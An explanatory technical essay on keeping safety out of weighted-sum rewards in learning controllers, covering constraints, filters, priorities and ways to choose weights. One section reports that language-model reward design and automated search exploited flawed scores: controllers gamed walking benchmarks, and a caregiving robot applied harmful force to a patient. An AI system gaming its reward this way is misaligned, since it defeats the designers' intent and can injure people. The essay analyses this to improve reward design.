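In a weighted sum, a large enough saving can outweigh any risk. Designers can prevent this by taking safety out of the sum. They can set a limit that the controller must meet, correct unsafe actions before they reach the plant, or rank safety above every other attribute. They can also keep a single total but combine the scores with a formula that makes it harder for good scores to offset bad ones.

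Making safety a constraint, a filter or a first priority does not fix a bad proxy. If the transformer's designers replace their weight on oil temperature with a limit on it, the controller can still overheat the windings by running the load in bursts.

### Training with a limit

The usual way to give a learning controller a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler give the standard form:

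maximise the expected total of R, subject to: expected total of C ≤ b

R is the reward, C is a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, and b is a budget that the designer fixes in advance. A controller can have several costs, each with its own budget.

Since most training algorithms need a single number, a common method turns the problem back into a weighted sum, R − λ·C, and lets the algorithm find the weight λ (lambda). After each round of training, it makes this update:

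new λ = max(0, old λ + α × (measured cost − b))

The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and α sets the size of each step. λ rises when the controller exceeds its budget and falls when the controller is under budget.

Take the cable with the 90 °C limit, during the shortage in which each degree above the limit saves £60. Suppose the controller can hold the cable at 90 °C or run it at 95 °C, and the designer allows an average excess of 1 °C. Let λ start at 50 and α be 2:

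| Round | λ | Cheaper choice | Excess (°C) | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 95 °C | 5 | 58 |
| 2 | 58 | 95 °C | 5 | 66 |
| 3 | 66 | 90 °C | 0 | 64 |
| 4 | 64 | 90 °C | 0 | 62 |
| 5 | 62 | 90 °C | 0 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | tie (say 90 °C) | 0 | 58 |
| 7 | 58 | 95 °C | 5 | 66 |

From round 2, the pattern repeats every five rounds, and the excess averages exactly 1 °C. The multiplier settles close to £60, which is the saving per degree, although nobody supplied that figure. A fixed penalty of £50 failed in the same shortage.

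The designer still has to choose b, but an engineer can check an allowance of 1 °C against the cable's specifications, which don't give a figure in pounds per degree. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) recommended constraints partly because designers then don't have to pick penalty coefficients by hand.

Making safety a constraint can save a lot of weight tuning. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a search for penalty weights in a navigation task with up to three extra requirements, such as looking at a marker 90% of the time. The researchers tried seven weights for each requirement. When the marker was the only requirement, every weight produced a policy that satisfied it, and many of those policies also navigated well. With three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced a policy that met them all and navigated well.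 The seven values spanned a hundredfold range, so a finer search might have succeeded, but even with seven values, each extra requirement multiplies the number of training runs by seven.

A fixed weight can also work well. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot had to walk without tilting too far. Two methods that recomputed their weights during training kept it within the limits throughout, and so did a fixed penalty that the researchers chose by grid search. So the multiplier's main advantage may be that it removes the need for that search.

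The multiplier only reflects conditions that occurred in training. If the shortage comes after training, the policy still reflects the old multiplier. Girstl and colleagues note that a new cost function usually means retraining from scratch, which is a problem for power grids, where plants open and close. Their method learns the cost functions separately from the controlled system's behaviour and so adapts faster, but they tested it only in a simple two-dimensional maze.

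### Keeping the multiplier running

Training has to stop at some point. If it stops at round 2 or round 7 of the cable example, the finished controller always runs at 95 °C, so its average excess is five times the permitted amount. If it stops at any round in between, the controller never uses its allowance.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Girstl and colleagues write that the method is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy, given unlimited data. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that in general it isn't, and their counterexample is a patrol robot that no fixed weights can train. Both teams cite the theorem that the best total under the constraints equals the best weighted total at the right multipliers. In the cable example, the two are equal at λ = 60. But every choice of temperature has the same weighted total at that multiplier, so knowing the right multiplier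 doesn't identify the right policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument.

Their remedy is state augmentation. The designers train a policy that takes λ as an input alongside the state of the plant, so that it learns the best response to any multiplier. They keep updating λ after training, in periods of fixed length. The controller would run the cable hot in one period out of five and cool in the other four. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages then meet every limit with probability one, and that the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most α·B²/2, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss its limit. A smaller α therefore brings the reward closer to the best possible but slows the multiplier's response to a violation.

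### A safe average can hide a disaster

A limit on an average allows rare disasters. Suppose a controller runs a transformer for 10,000 hours and incurs a safety penalty of 10 in 10 of those hours and zero in the rest. The average penalty is 100/10,000 = 0.01 per hour, so the controller meets a limit of 0.01. A controller that incurs a harmless penalty of 0.01 every hour has the same average.

State augmentation doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. A long safe period lowers the multiplier to zero, and the controller then puts no weight on safety until the next update. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also start every multiplier at zero, so the same is true when the controller first enters service.

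Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the limit to every run separately. Their controller keeps track of how much of its safety budget remains:

next budget = (budget − cost of this step)/γ

The run starts with a budget of d, and γ is a discount factor, set to 1 in the experiments. The controller incurs the ordinary cost of its task while the budget is at or above zero, and an infinite penalty once it drops below zero. If any policy has a finite expected total cost, the best policy must therefore stay within budget with probability one. The controller can also observe its remaining budget and take fewer risks as it shrinks.

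Sootla and colleagues compared their budget method with two methods that limit the average safety cost, using a simulated double pendulum (two rods joined end to end) that had to balance while avoiding certain angles. Both average-based methods learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely, and some runs resembled those of a controller with no limit. When Sootla and colleagues added the budget to three standard algorithms in a simpler pendulum task, every test run stayed within the limit. In a harder navigation task, a few runs still exceeded it.

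The guarantee depends on the infinite penalty, which a computer can't use in training. Sootla and colleagues replaced it with a finite number, 200 in the double pendulum task. Fewer runs had unusually high safety costs when they raised this number from 0 to 100, but some reappeared at 10,000 or more, probably for numerical reasons. The differences were small. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) found a similar dependence in a grid world, where penalties of 1, 5 and 10 worked well but 0.001 was little better than no penalty. So designers again have to choose a penalty by hand, though a fairly wide range of values seems to work well.

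The size of the budget matters more. In the 10,000-hour example, a budget of 100 for the whole run allows the same 10 disastrous hours. To exclude them, the designer has to set the budget below 10, the cost of a single such hour. No budget can rule out events that depend on chance. If every load carries some risk of fire, no policy can guarantee that there will be no fires, so the designer has to limit something the controller can keep within bounds, such as temperature.

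Sootla and colleagues' method also doesn't prevent violations during training, so the controller has to learn in a simulator or on a plant that can withstand them.

### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter sits between the controller and the plant. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse a common kind, which lets safe actions through and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe action:

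filtered action = the action a′ nearest to a for which s(x, a′) ≤ 0

Here x is the state of the plant, a is the controller's action, and the function s is zero or negative for safe actions. Unlike a multiplier, the filter can protect the plant during training as well as afterwards.

An action counts as safe only if it leaves a way to stay safe from then on. Suppose a car is 50 m from a stopped lorry and can brake at 6 m/s². The highest speed from which it can still stop is √(2 × 6 × 50) ≈ 24.5 m/s, or 88 km/h. The filter must therefore block any higher speed at that point, about two seconds before the car would reach the lorry.

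The filter therefore depends on a correct model. If ice reduces the braking to 2 m/s², the filter still allows 24.5 m/s, and the car hits the lorry at 20 m/s even with its brakes fully on. A cautious designer could always assume the worst braking, but then the car would have to slow to about 14 m/s at the same distance even on a dry road.

Filters can also make driving unpleasant. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter intervenes only near the boundary of the safe region, so it makes repeated, jerky corrections when a controller keeps heading for the boundary.

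One solution is to train the controller with the filter in place so that it learns to stay away from the boundary, but the filter hides how unsafe each request was. If a filter caps the transformer's load at 80%, requests for 85%, 100% and 120% all become 80% and earn the same reward, so the controller can't learn that 120% was worse than 85%. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to reduce the reward in proportion to the size of each correction, and they cite earlier studies, including one on real quadrotor drones, in which controllers trained this way often performed better.

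The deduction is again a weight set by hand, but it does less harm here. If the designer sets it too low, the controller learns more slowly or relies too much on the filter, but the filter still blocks unsafe actions.

### A menu of safe controllers

Designers can avoid corrections altogether by offering the controller only safe options. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, did this for a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. Their learning controller picks from a fixed list of feedback settings instead of commanding the rotors directly. These settings determine how strongly the drone reacts to errors in its position, speed and other quantities. The designers intend every setting to make the same safe set of states forward-invariant, which means that a drone that starts inside the set never leaves it.

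Within that list, the controller still maximises a weighted sum, with penalties for position error, tilt, effort and switching between settings. Tsai and colleagues compared the trained policy with three that chose some or all of their settings at random:

| Policy | Average reward | Average number of switches | Largest pitch angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° |
| 10% random | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° |
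| 30% random | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° |
| Fully random | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° |

Each of the four policies made 40 ten-second flights, and none of the 160 ended unsafely. The fully random policy earned by far the lowest reward but was almost as steady as the trained one, so bad weights in this design should make the drone inefficient without making it unsafe.

All the flights were simulated, although some captions in the paper call them a "physical evaluation". None of the 160 flights failed, but the true failure rate could still be nearly 2% per flight at the usual 95% confidence level. The case for safety therefore depends on the proof, which assumes that the designers know the drone's dynamics and that the path it has to follow is smooth. If a rotor were damaged, the first assumption would no longer hold.

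The proof also has a gap. It shows that the drone is stable under each setting, but it gives each setting its own safe region. Switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable, because one can push the state outwards in a direction that the other's region doesn't cover. To allow any order of switching, the proof needs a single region that every setting preserves, and it doesn't establish one. The random flights suggest that the drone does stay safe in practice.

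### Ranking safety first

A lexicographic ordering compares options the way a dictionary orders words. It looks at the most important attribute first and considers the second only if the options tie on the first. A rulebook for a driverless car extends this to a ranked list of rules, with a measure of how badly each possible path breaks each rule. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and the car has three options:

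| Option | Collision | Shortfall from 1 m clearance | Time across the centre line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | none | 0 | 0 | 5 minutes |
| Squeeze past | none | 0.6 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the centre line | none | 0 | 3 seconds | 0 |

If the designers rank the rules in column order, the car waits, and it would wait even for an hour, because delay counts only between options that tie on every column to its left. If they rank delay above the centre-line rule, the car crosses, but it would also spend a minute on the wrong side of the road to save a second.

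The main objection to giving safety strict priority is that the controller will give up any amount of efficiency for a trivial gain in safety. Even on a normal day, when full load carries a fire risk of only one in a million per hour, the controller would choose reduced load every hour. Efficiency could affect the choice only if the two loads carried exactly the same risk, and measured risks are almost never exactly equal. In decision theory, strict priority also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because no chance of a fire is small enough for a saving to make up for it.

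The standard reply is to use a threshold. If the designers treat all fire risks below one in 100,000 per hour as equal, the controller uses full load on a normal day and reduced load in the heat wave. This answers the objection about trivial gains, but the choice of threshold then matters a great deal, because a risk just below it counts as zero while one just above it outweighs any number of customers without power.

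A priority with a threshold selects the same option as a constraint whenever some option meets the threshold. If none does, the constraint has no solution, while the priority still selects the option with the lowest risk.

### LexiSafe's results

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to controllers that learn from recorded data rather than by experimenting on the plant. In each training step, the algorithm first changes the policy to lower its safety cost, then changes it again to raise its reward. To stop the second phase from undoing the first, it penalises cost with a Lagrange multiplier. Safety is a priority with a threshold here, because a policy counts as safe if its average cost is below a set level. Like any limit on an average, this can fail to rule out rare disasters.

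They compared it with five other methods on 12 simulated robot tasks. The averages below come from their results for each task. A cost of 1 means the policy has reached its limit.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 12 of 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LSPC-O | 12 of 12 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| FISOR | 12 of 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| BC-Safe | 9 of 12 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
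| CPQ | 7 of 12 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| COptiDICE | 4 of 12 | 0.52 | 2.45 |

LexiSafe earned the highest reward of the three methods that were safe on every task. It beat LSPC-O, which uses separate models for safety and performance, by only 0.06, and it used almost three times as much of its safety budget as LSPC-O did. That is a good trade if the designers chose the budget carefully. If they guessed, LSPC-O's larger safety margin may be worth more than the extra reward.

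None of these five competing methods is a plain weighted sum. Yang and colleagues tested weighted sums separately, in a driving simulator with one cost for crashes and another for speeding. They fixed the speeding weight at 1 and tried crash weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. They report that none of these settings produced a satisfactory policy, and that raising the crash weight didn't reliably reduce violations. LexiSafe kept both costs within their limits, whichever it ranked first.

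This result is weaker evidence for strict priority than it seems. The paper shows the weighted results only in a chart, without giving the numbers. A weight of 5,000 should make crashes unattractive to any algorithm that optimises its objective well, so the failure is probably due in part to how the algorithm learned from recordings. LexiSafe also had a multiplier that adjusted itself during training, which the weighted versions lacked, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of ranking safety first from the benefit of an adjustable weight.

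### Scoring by the worst term

Another way to limit compensation is to keep one number but replace the sum with the lowest score:

U = min(u1, u2, …, un)

In the test of the PRISM reactor's formula, plan A had eight perfect scores and a hot core, while plan B had nine small deviations. The sum ranked plan A higher. Ranking the plans by their lowest score instead puts plan B well ahead, with 0.712 against −1.11 for plan A.

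The minimum ignores everything except the worst score. A plan with one variable at −1.11 ties with a plan that has all nine there. A soft minimum is a compromise that gives low scores extra influence without discarding the others:

U = −(1/k) × ln(average of exp(−k·u))

When k is close to zero, this is nearly the ordinary average, and as k grows it approaches the minimum. Plan B scores 0.71 for any k, because all its variables are equal. Plan A's score depends heavily on k:

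| k | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | A |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.71 | B |
| 5 | −0.67 | 0.71 | B |

The designer now has to choose k, which sets how much compensation to allow. One number is easier to check than nine weights, but the scores must still be on comparable scales because taking the minimum compares them directly.

Rao and colleagues take the minimum of long-run values, because a learning controller can't simply use the minimum as its reward at each step. Their controller learns two estimates together: how much task reward it can still collect, and how close its policy will come to failure. The second estimate caps the first. The cap is high far from danger, so the controller pursues its task. As danger approaches, the cap drops below the expected reward, and only greater safety can improve the score.

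The paper reports almost no safety violations in simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances, and proves that the method converges when there are finitely many states and actions. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks used in the experiments. The method also scales the safety margin to match the size of the task rewards. If a designer counts a distance of 1 m as 10 points instead of 100, the cap is ten times lower and the controller becomes cautious much sooner. The choice of scale therefore partly sets the trade-off between safety and task reward, as a weight would.

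### When no option meets every limit

Sometimes there is no safe option, as when a cable is already above its limit or a load falls off a lorry just in front of a car. The guarantee from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues applies only if at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. The filters that Markgraf and colleagues analyse are guaranteed to work only in states where at least one safe action exists.

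A multiplier method still produces some behaviour when the limits conflict, but nobody has chosen it. Suppose the transformer's designers set two limits for the heat wave: the windings must average no more than 110 °C, and on average no more than 5% of demand may go unserved. The controller has two options:

- Serve everyone, which heats the windings to 120 °C.
- Keep the windings at 110 °C, which leaves 20% of demand unserved.

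No mixture of the two options meets both limits. The multipliers therefore grow without bound and eventually outweigh the reward, and the controller alternates between the options. With equal step sizes, it overheats the windings in 60% of rounds. Measuring temperature in Fahrenheit, with nothing else changed, lowers this to about 41%. The temperature unit therefore affects how the controller chooses between damaging the transformer and leaving the district without power.

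When there is only one limit and no plan can meet it, the controller can find the smallest possible violation, relax the limit by that amount, and then optimise everything else. With two limits in different units, there is no smallest overall violation until someone decides how many degrees count as much as 1% of unserved demand. That number is a weight, like the penalty prices that grid operators use in electricity dispatch. A strict ranking of the limits avoids the number, but ranking temperature first could cut off the whole district to keep the windings half a degree cooler.

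Such a penalty is still better than an ordinary weight because it applies only when the controller can't meet its limits. In normal operation, a badly chosen value therefore does no harm but also goes unnoticed.

Some plants can avoid choosing which constraints to violate when no plan satisfies them all. In Oak Ridge's design, the protection system could still shut the reactor down if the elimination step rejected every plan. A power grid in a shortage has no equivalent fallback, so its operators have to rank the possible violations in advance, for conditions they have rarely seen.

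## How can weights be chosen and checked before use?

With constraints, filters and strict priorities, fewer decisions depend on the weights, but designers still need weights for the attributes that stay in the sum and penalties for breaking limits that a controller may have to break. Most choose these by trial and error. Knox and colleagues asked driving researchers how they had designed their rewards and received answers about eight papers. In all eight cases, the researchers had written a linear reward, trained a controller on it, and then adjusted the weights or the attributes until the car drove well enough.

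### Tuning by trial and error

A trained controller's behaviour depends on both the reward and the training algorithm. Designers who adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right may therefore be correcting for a quirk of the algorithm, and the same weights could work badly with a different algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023).

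The test world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, in which the animal is not hungry. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained controllers on 5,196 such rewards with one algorithm, then changed the algorithm's settings, such as the discount factor γ. The rankings of the rewards at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). With one of the rewards, the animal averaged about 13,000 steps without hunger over a whole training run at γ = 0.99 and about 94,000 at γ = 0.8. The team also compared four algorithms on 107 expert-written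 rewards, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because the rankings come from only ten training runs per reward. The 13,000 and 94,000 figures are less affected by noise because they are averages over 1,000 runs.

The team then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to pick a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. For 53% of them, the final reward would have made even a perfect learner behave badly in at least one layout of the grid. Many of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together but failed when they were in opposite corners. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and finished with one that suited the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard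 algorithms.

The usual mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed in isolation. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to drink forever, because a controller could collect 0.3 at every step by keeping the animal at the water.

This was a single toy problem, but it had only four numbers to set, and a plant controller usually has more attributes and a much slower simulator. A safety weight found by trial and error is specific to its training set-up. If the team later switches to a better algorithm or a larger network, the weight may no longer produce the behaviour they approved.

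Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers can use it to adjust separate hints that speed up learning, or to correct the reward when watching the controller has changed their minds about what they want. Neither use changes the description of the task to suit the algorithm.

### Trial and error by language model

Language models can now run this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several systems that do so, including Eureka. In one run, Eureka's language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The controller trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, and the one trained on the worst never succeeded.

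Most rewards that these systems write are weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly retune the coefficients. The researchers think this is why extra rounds bring diminishing returns. Only four of the 30 design choices they tested clearly helped, including simple ones such as summarising the feedback for the model.

Automated search is also good at exploiting flaws in the score that guides it. On simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two raters judged all nine unnatural. Both raters were authors on the paper, so their judgments need repeating. The researchers then wrote scripts that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In a caregiving simulation, a robot earned a high score for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons,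 enough to cause severe pain. The simulator measured this force, so the finding doesn't depend on a rater's judgment. A separate score for human preferences in the same simulator rated the robot poorly, so checking that score would have caught the problem.

### Deriving weights from comparisons

Designers can choose weights without involving the training algorithm by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a three-step procedure.

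The designers first list their objectives and ask why each one matters until they reach the most basic ones. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", for example, are both ways to save time. They then choose something measurable for each basic objective, which may be only a proxy for it. In their own example, Shi and Knox measure collisions by peak acceleration. A car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian also has a high peak acceleration, so this measure would penalise the manoeuvre that prevents the collision.

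The second step removes duplicates. The designers draw a diagram of which measurements affect which, and an algorithm finds the cheapest set that accounts for the rest. A measurement needs no term of its own if the set already covers everything that determines it. The PRISM reactor's designers, for example, could drop the core outlet temperature because two of their other variables determine it.

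The third step finds the weights. Take a grid controller with two attributes, running cost and unserved demand:

penalty = w1 × cost in thousands of pounds + w2 × unserved demand in MWh

The designers ask the operators two questions:

- Would you spend £3,000 to avoid cutting off 1 MWh of demand? They would, so w2 is more than 3 × w1.
- Would you spend £20,000? They wouldn't, so w2 is less than 20 × w1.

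The ratio w2/w1 therefore lies between 3 and 20. A third question, at £10,000, would narrow the range to 3–10 or 10–20. On a graph with the two weights as axes, each answer corresponds to a straight line through the origin and rules out everything on one side of it, so the remaining weights form a wedge. With more attributes, the lines become planes and the remaining weights form a polytope, a region with flat faces. For a given precision, the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

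The designers don't have to narrow this region to a single set of weights. If every ratio from 3 to 20 selects the same plan in all the conditions they have simulated, a more exact ratio wouldn't change the plan in those conditions. If the plans differ in some condition, they know which ratio to ask about next.

Shi and Knox choose each question so that either answer removes a large part of the region, and the answers can never contradict one another. They count this as an advantage, but it also means the procedure can't detect a mistake. If a tired operator mistakenly says no to the £3,000 question, every later question will concern ratios below 3, and no answer will conflict with the error. Asking a few questions twice would be an easy safeguard. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so we don't know how often people would make such mistakes.

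### Checking weights against a ranking

Designers who already have a set of weights can test it against people's preferences without training a controller. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run. An expert ranks several trajectories, the designers rank the same ones by total reward, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

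coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. A coefficient of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a driving reward gives 10 for a finished trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of finishing and a 10% chance of crashing, has an expected total of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

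The coefficient gives every pair the same importance, so the score can stay high despite a dangerous disagreement if there are many easy agreements. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, and a reward that gets only the gamble wrong would score (65 − 1)/66 ≈ 0.97. Designers of a safety-critical controller should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the food-and-water task. They picked the reward that trained better controllers 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, so the practitioners were working with perfect preferences.

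In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to choose eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. A human expert had marked the better landing in each of 15 pairs. All the participants could see the totals their weights gave these landings, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient. Controllers trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group that saw the coefficient and 20% of the time in the other group.

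The difference was only just statistically significant. If the reported standard errors describe the spread between participants, one person in the group without the coefficient found weights that worked nearly every time, and the other four found weights that almost never did. One different participant could have changed the result considerably. Even with the coefficient, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average, which led Muslimani and colleagues to train rewards automatically to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. Whether designers or an algorithm tune the weights, a high score on the pairs used for tuning is weak evidence, so the final check needs different pairs.

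### One environment at a time

Tuning also takes long because a change that corrects the behaviour in one situation often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write separate weights for each environment. Their method then infers a single set of true weights from all of them:

P(w | v1, v2, …) ∝ P(w) × P(v1 | w, environment 1) × P(v2 | w, environment 2) × …

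Here w is a candidate for the true weights, P(w) is its prior probability, and v1 and v2 are the weights the designer wrote for the first two environments. Each factor is large if the written weights produce behaviour in their own environment that scores well under w. He and Dragan later used the same assumption to find revealing test scenes.

Suppose the transformer's designers write a safety weight of 0.5 for normal days and 50 for heat waves. These weights lead to full load on a normal day, which is right if the true weight is below 15,000, and reduced load in a heat wave, which is right if it is above 1.75. The true weight is therefore probably between 1.75 and 15,000, and there is no special reason to choose the average of the two written weights, 25.25. The designers could narrow this very wide range by deciding what the controller should do on a merely warm day.

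Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on a grid navigation task and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep away from a person and a vase. Designing weights separately for each environment took 51% less time on average than tuning one set for all environments at once. In new environments, the shortfall from the best possible true reward was also 70% smaller. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained most but not all of the attributes. When every environment contained every attribute, the designer still had to balance them all at once, and the two approaches performed about equally.

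In further tests, people took longer on environments where few sets of weights gave the right behaviour, but these environments revealed more about the true weights. This is a reason to spend time on heat waves rather than normal days.

The participants had an easier job than real designers because Ratner and colleagues showed them the path the robot should take. The transformer's designers may disagree about whether to cut off customers in a heat wave, and the method can't resolve that disagreement.

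### Written weights as evidence

Ratner and colleagues took their inference method from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which applies it to a single reward that the designer has tuned for all the known environments. In the paper's example, a robot's designer never thought of lava. When the robot encounters lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless output, so the reward for crossing is arbitrary and the robot may drive in.

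The remedy, as in He and Dragan's method, is to treat the written reward only as evidence about the environments the designer considered. None of those contained lava, so almost any weight on lava would fit the designer's choices. A robot that plans for the worse weights in this range goes around the lava. In a milder example from Ratner and colleagues, a car tuned in clear weather would slow down on a wet road because the designer's weights are weak evidence about wet roads.

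The transformer's controller could be cautious in the same way. Suppose that on a warm day full load carries a fire risk of one in 10,000 per hour and gains the usual 0.015. Full load is then the right choice only if the true safety weight is below 150. The designers' two written weights are consistent with a true weight on either side of 150, so a cautious controller would reduce the load.

Booth and colleagues think their study supports this view of rewards, because their experts' rewards often worked in some layouts and failed in others.

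If plausible safety weights range up to 15,000, a cautious controller would give up full load whenever the fire risk rose above one in a million per hour, which could mean every day that is hotter than normal. In the heat wave, the cautious choice is unclear. If reliability was never at stake during tuning, its weight is as uncertain as the safety weight, and the worst case for cutting off customers may be as bad as the worst case for a fire.

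The method also works only if the unfamiliar situation shows up in the measurements. If the robot's classifier confidently labels lava as gravel, the robot will treat it as gravel under every plausible set of weights.

### Ordinary preferences and rare events

People can judge ordinary trajectories more easily than rare ones, so designers will be tempted to collect preferences mostly about ordinary conditions. A weighted sum with fixed weights applies those preferences to rare conditions too. If 1 MWh of unserved demand is valued at between £3,000 and £20,000 on a mild day, the same range applies in a heat wave. But operators who answered with a mild day in mind may have been thinking of inconveniences such as cold dinners, and in extreme heat a power cut can kill. They might give a much higher figure for a heat wave, but designers will only find out by asking about one.

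Ordinary comparisons also provide no information about the weight on a rare outcome, because trajectories without a fire all have the same safety score. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their coefficient can miss a reward's faults if the trajectories all come from a narrow range of situations, so they recommend ranking trajectories with clearly different behaviour. In the food-and-water task, 12 such trajectories gave nearly the same results as 1,200, but that task has no rare disasters.

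Designers can invent the missing trajectories, as Shi and Knox propose, and describe definite outcomes so that people don't have to judge tiny probabilities. At £2,000 an hour, a year of full load saves about £17.5 million. Designers could ask operators whether they would accept one transformer fire in exchange for that saving, and then for two years' savings. If the operators refuse the first trade and accept the second, they put the cost of a fire between £17.5 million and £35 million. They have also accepted one fire every two years, the rate at which a £35 million fire would cancel the savings. Operators who find that rate unacceptable need a limit on risk as well as a price for a fire.

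Shi and Knox acknowledge that people may struggle with unfamiliar hypotheticals and suggest asking about more familiar situations. For a safety weight, this could remove the most important questions. No procedure can include questions about conditions that nobody has thought of.

### Writing down what the controller optimises

Other people can check the weights only if the designers record them. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten driving papers, and only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run. They recommend publishing the whole specification and the reasons for it, partly because writing it out may reveal mistakes.

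*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers keep up to date after a system enters service. It records what the system optimises, the assumptions behind that choice and each later change. For the transformer, it could list the weights, the range behind each score and the conditions covered in tuning. An entry stating that nobody had tested the controller above 35 °C would help an operator during a heat wave.

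In the European Union, Annex IV of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to document "what the system is designed to optimise for". They will also have to explain their key design choices, which should cover the weights, although the annex doesn't mention weights by name. The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. For these systems the duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the amendment took effect in July.

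The term "safety component" may exclude some of the controllers that most need such a record. A recital to the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect people or the infrastructure itself but are not needed for it to function. A grid does need the controller that runs it from hour to hour, so the controller's provider could argue that the duty doesn't apply, even if the objective includes a safety weight.

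## Should the weights change while the controller runs?

Fixed weights put the same value on a lost megawatt-hour on a mild day and in a heat wave, even when operators would not. Designers can let the weights vary in three ways:

- A schedule gives the controller one set of weights for each operating mode, such as normal, alert and emergency.
- An algorithm adjusts the weights in response to recent results.
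- Training produces several policies for different weights, and a person chooses among them.

### One set of weights for each mode

Suppose reducing the transformer's load in a heat wave cuts off 5 MWh of demand an hour and adds £2,000 to running costs, and a fire costs £20 million. At a mild-day value of £10,000 per MWh, reducing the load costs £52,000 an hour, which is worthwhile once the fire risk exceeds 0.26%. At a heat-wave value of £100,000 per MWh, the cost rises to £502,000 and the threshold to 2.5%. If the risk is 2%, a controller using the mild-day value cuts off customers whom it would keep supplied if it used the heat-wave value.

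A schedule for changing the weights is useful when the rate at which the controller trades one objective for another should change. Designers don't need one just because the danger has grown, since the formula already multiplies the loss from a fire by its probability.

One fixed formula can do the same job as a schedule of weights if it includes the outdoor temperature. The designers could let the value of a lost megawatt-hour rise linearly from £10,000 at 25 °C to £100,000 at 40 °C, which avoids a sudden jump between modes. A schedule has the advantage that a regulator can read and approve its three rows of numbers.

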